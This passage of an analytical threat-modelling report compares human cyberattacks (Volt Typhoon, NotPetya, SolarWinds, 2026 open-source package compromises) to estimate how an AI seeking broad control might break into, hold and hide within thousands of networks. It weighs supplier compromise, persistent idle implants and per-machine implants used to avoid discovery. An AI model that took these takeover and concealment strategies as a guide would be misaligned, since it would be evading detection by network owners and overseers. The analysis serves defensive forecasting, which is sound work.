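Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, is one example. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, although China denies involvement. The group usually got in by exploiting flaws in routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. It then used valid accounts and the victim's own administrative tools, which made its activity look like normal work. In this report's terms, the group used direct exploitation, followed by stolen credentials.

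The Russian military hackers behind NotPetya took the opposite route. In June 2017, they distributed this destructive malware through updates to M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian companies used for accounting and tax. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. It spread through networks on its own and reached multinational companies that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk.

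The difference between these attacks fits the invented example. Volt Typhoon wanted particular organisations, each very valuable to it, so it entered them directly. The NotPetya hackers seem to have wanted to hurt Ukrainian business as a whole, and a supplier that served much of it was a convenient way in. But two cases are easy to explain after the fact, and the groups may have had other reasons, such as existing access to the supplier.

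An analyst could try to correct for the differences between human attackers and an AI by giving more weight to attackers whose goals resemble the AI's. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI wants broad control and a 40% chance that it has ordinary goals. For ordinary goals, she uses Mandiant's figure of 5% for third-party compromise. For broad control, she uses 50%, because one of her two cases, Volt Typhoon and NotPetya, went through a supplier. She then predicts a 32% chance that the AI will go through a supplier (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%), more than six times Mandiant's figure.

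That prediction is almost useless because it rests on one supplier attack in two cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 99%, so the weighted prediction could be anywhere from about 3% to 61%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it treats the two cases as a random sample, and both are famous partly because they were unusual. They also had different goals, so they may not belong in the same group.

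Recent attacks on open-source software may be a better comparison, because some of the attackers placed little value on each victim. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how the criminal group TeamPCP tampered with free software packages between February and May 2026, mostly to steal passwords and access keys from whoever installed them. The group sold the stolen data or worked with extortion gangs. A single stolen password may not be worth much, but attackers can collect a great many by tampering with a popular package.

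In March 2026, a North Korean group took over the account of a developer who maintained axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published versions with a hidden backdoor. The package's registry removed them within three hours. At its average rate, axios would be downloaded about 1.8 million times in three hours, although many of those downloads would probably be of older, safe versions. Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

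Vanderlee and Carrera contrast these open-source campaigns with attacks on a company's own software or updates, such as SolarWinds. Attacks like SolarWinds remain rare, and most of those from 2025 and early 2026 were espionage with deliberately limited targets. Open-source attacks take much less planning, but defenders usually discover them much sooner. An AI that needed only brief access to many machines might accept earlier discovery, while one that wanted lasting control probably would not.

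### Keeping and using the access

The payoff of 3,820 holds only if an attacker gets the full value of a network as soon as it gets in. This was nearly true of NotPetya, which did its damage without further instructions. But an attacker that wants to run programs on its victims' machines for months also has to keep its access while owners change passwords, replace computers and install new security software.

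If keeping and using each network subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the total for either one-to-many route falls from 3,820 to 1,820. If it subtracts more than about 0.96, the attack isn't worth making. If each network needed an hour of skilled work a week, the total would be 10,000 hours, or the work of 250 people. A human group would struggle to supply that, but an AI with plenty of cheap labour might manage it.

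Staying hidden in 10,000 networks would be harder than staying hidden in a few. Even if the chance of being discovered in each network is only 0.01% a month, the chance of being discovered in at least one of them that month is 63%. To keep one discovery from exposing the rest, the attacker could prepare a different implant for each machine, as the SolarWinds attackers did. But they did this for a small number of victims, and Microsoft still called it "an incredible effort".

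An AI that wants broad control has to choose between using its access and protecting it. It could leave most of its implants idle until it needs them, which would save work and attract less attention. The SolarWinds attackers shut down copies of their backdoor on networks that didn't interest them, but an AI might keep such copies in place, because a network with no secrets worth stealing could still be useful to it later.

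### What goals imply for patterns 2 and 3

Human state groups spread an implant widely but follow up on few victims (pattern 3) because only a few interest them and each follow-up puts the rest of the operation at risk. An AI looking for one laboratory's files would have the same reasons, so it should show the same pattern. An AI that valued every network would have much less reason to be selective. It might still follow up on few victims for months to avoid discovery, so a small number of follow-ups would not show that its goals were narrow. Implants that keep running in organisations with nothing worth stealing would be better evidence of a broad goal.

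Attackers' goals also partly explain why supplier compromise is rarer than direct entry (pattern 2). A ransomware gang can make money from any company that pays, and a spy agency often wants only a few organisations, so neither usually needs to enter thousands at once. An AI with a broad goal would need to, so human attackers' habit of entering organisations one at a time is a poor guide to what it would do. Supplier compromise could still remain rare, because such an AI could instead exploit flaws that many organisations share. Mandiant and Verizon would count those break-ins as direct exploitation, so their figures might hardly change even though the AI had chosen its route for a very different reason.
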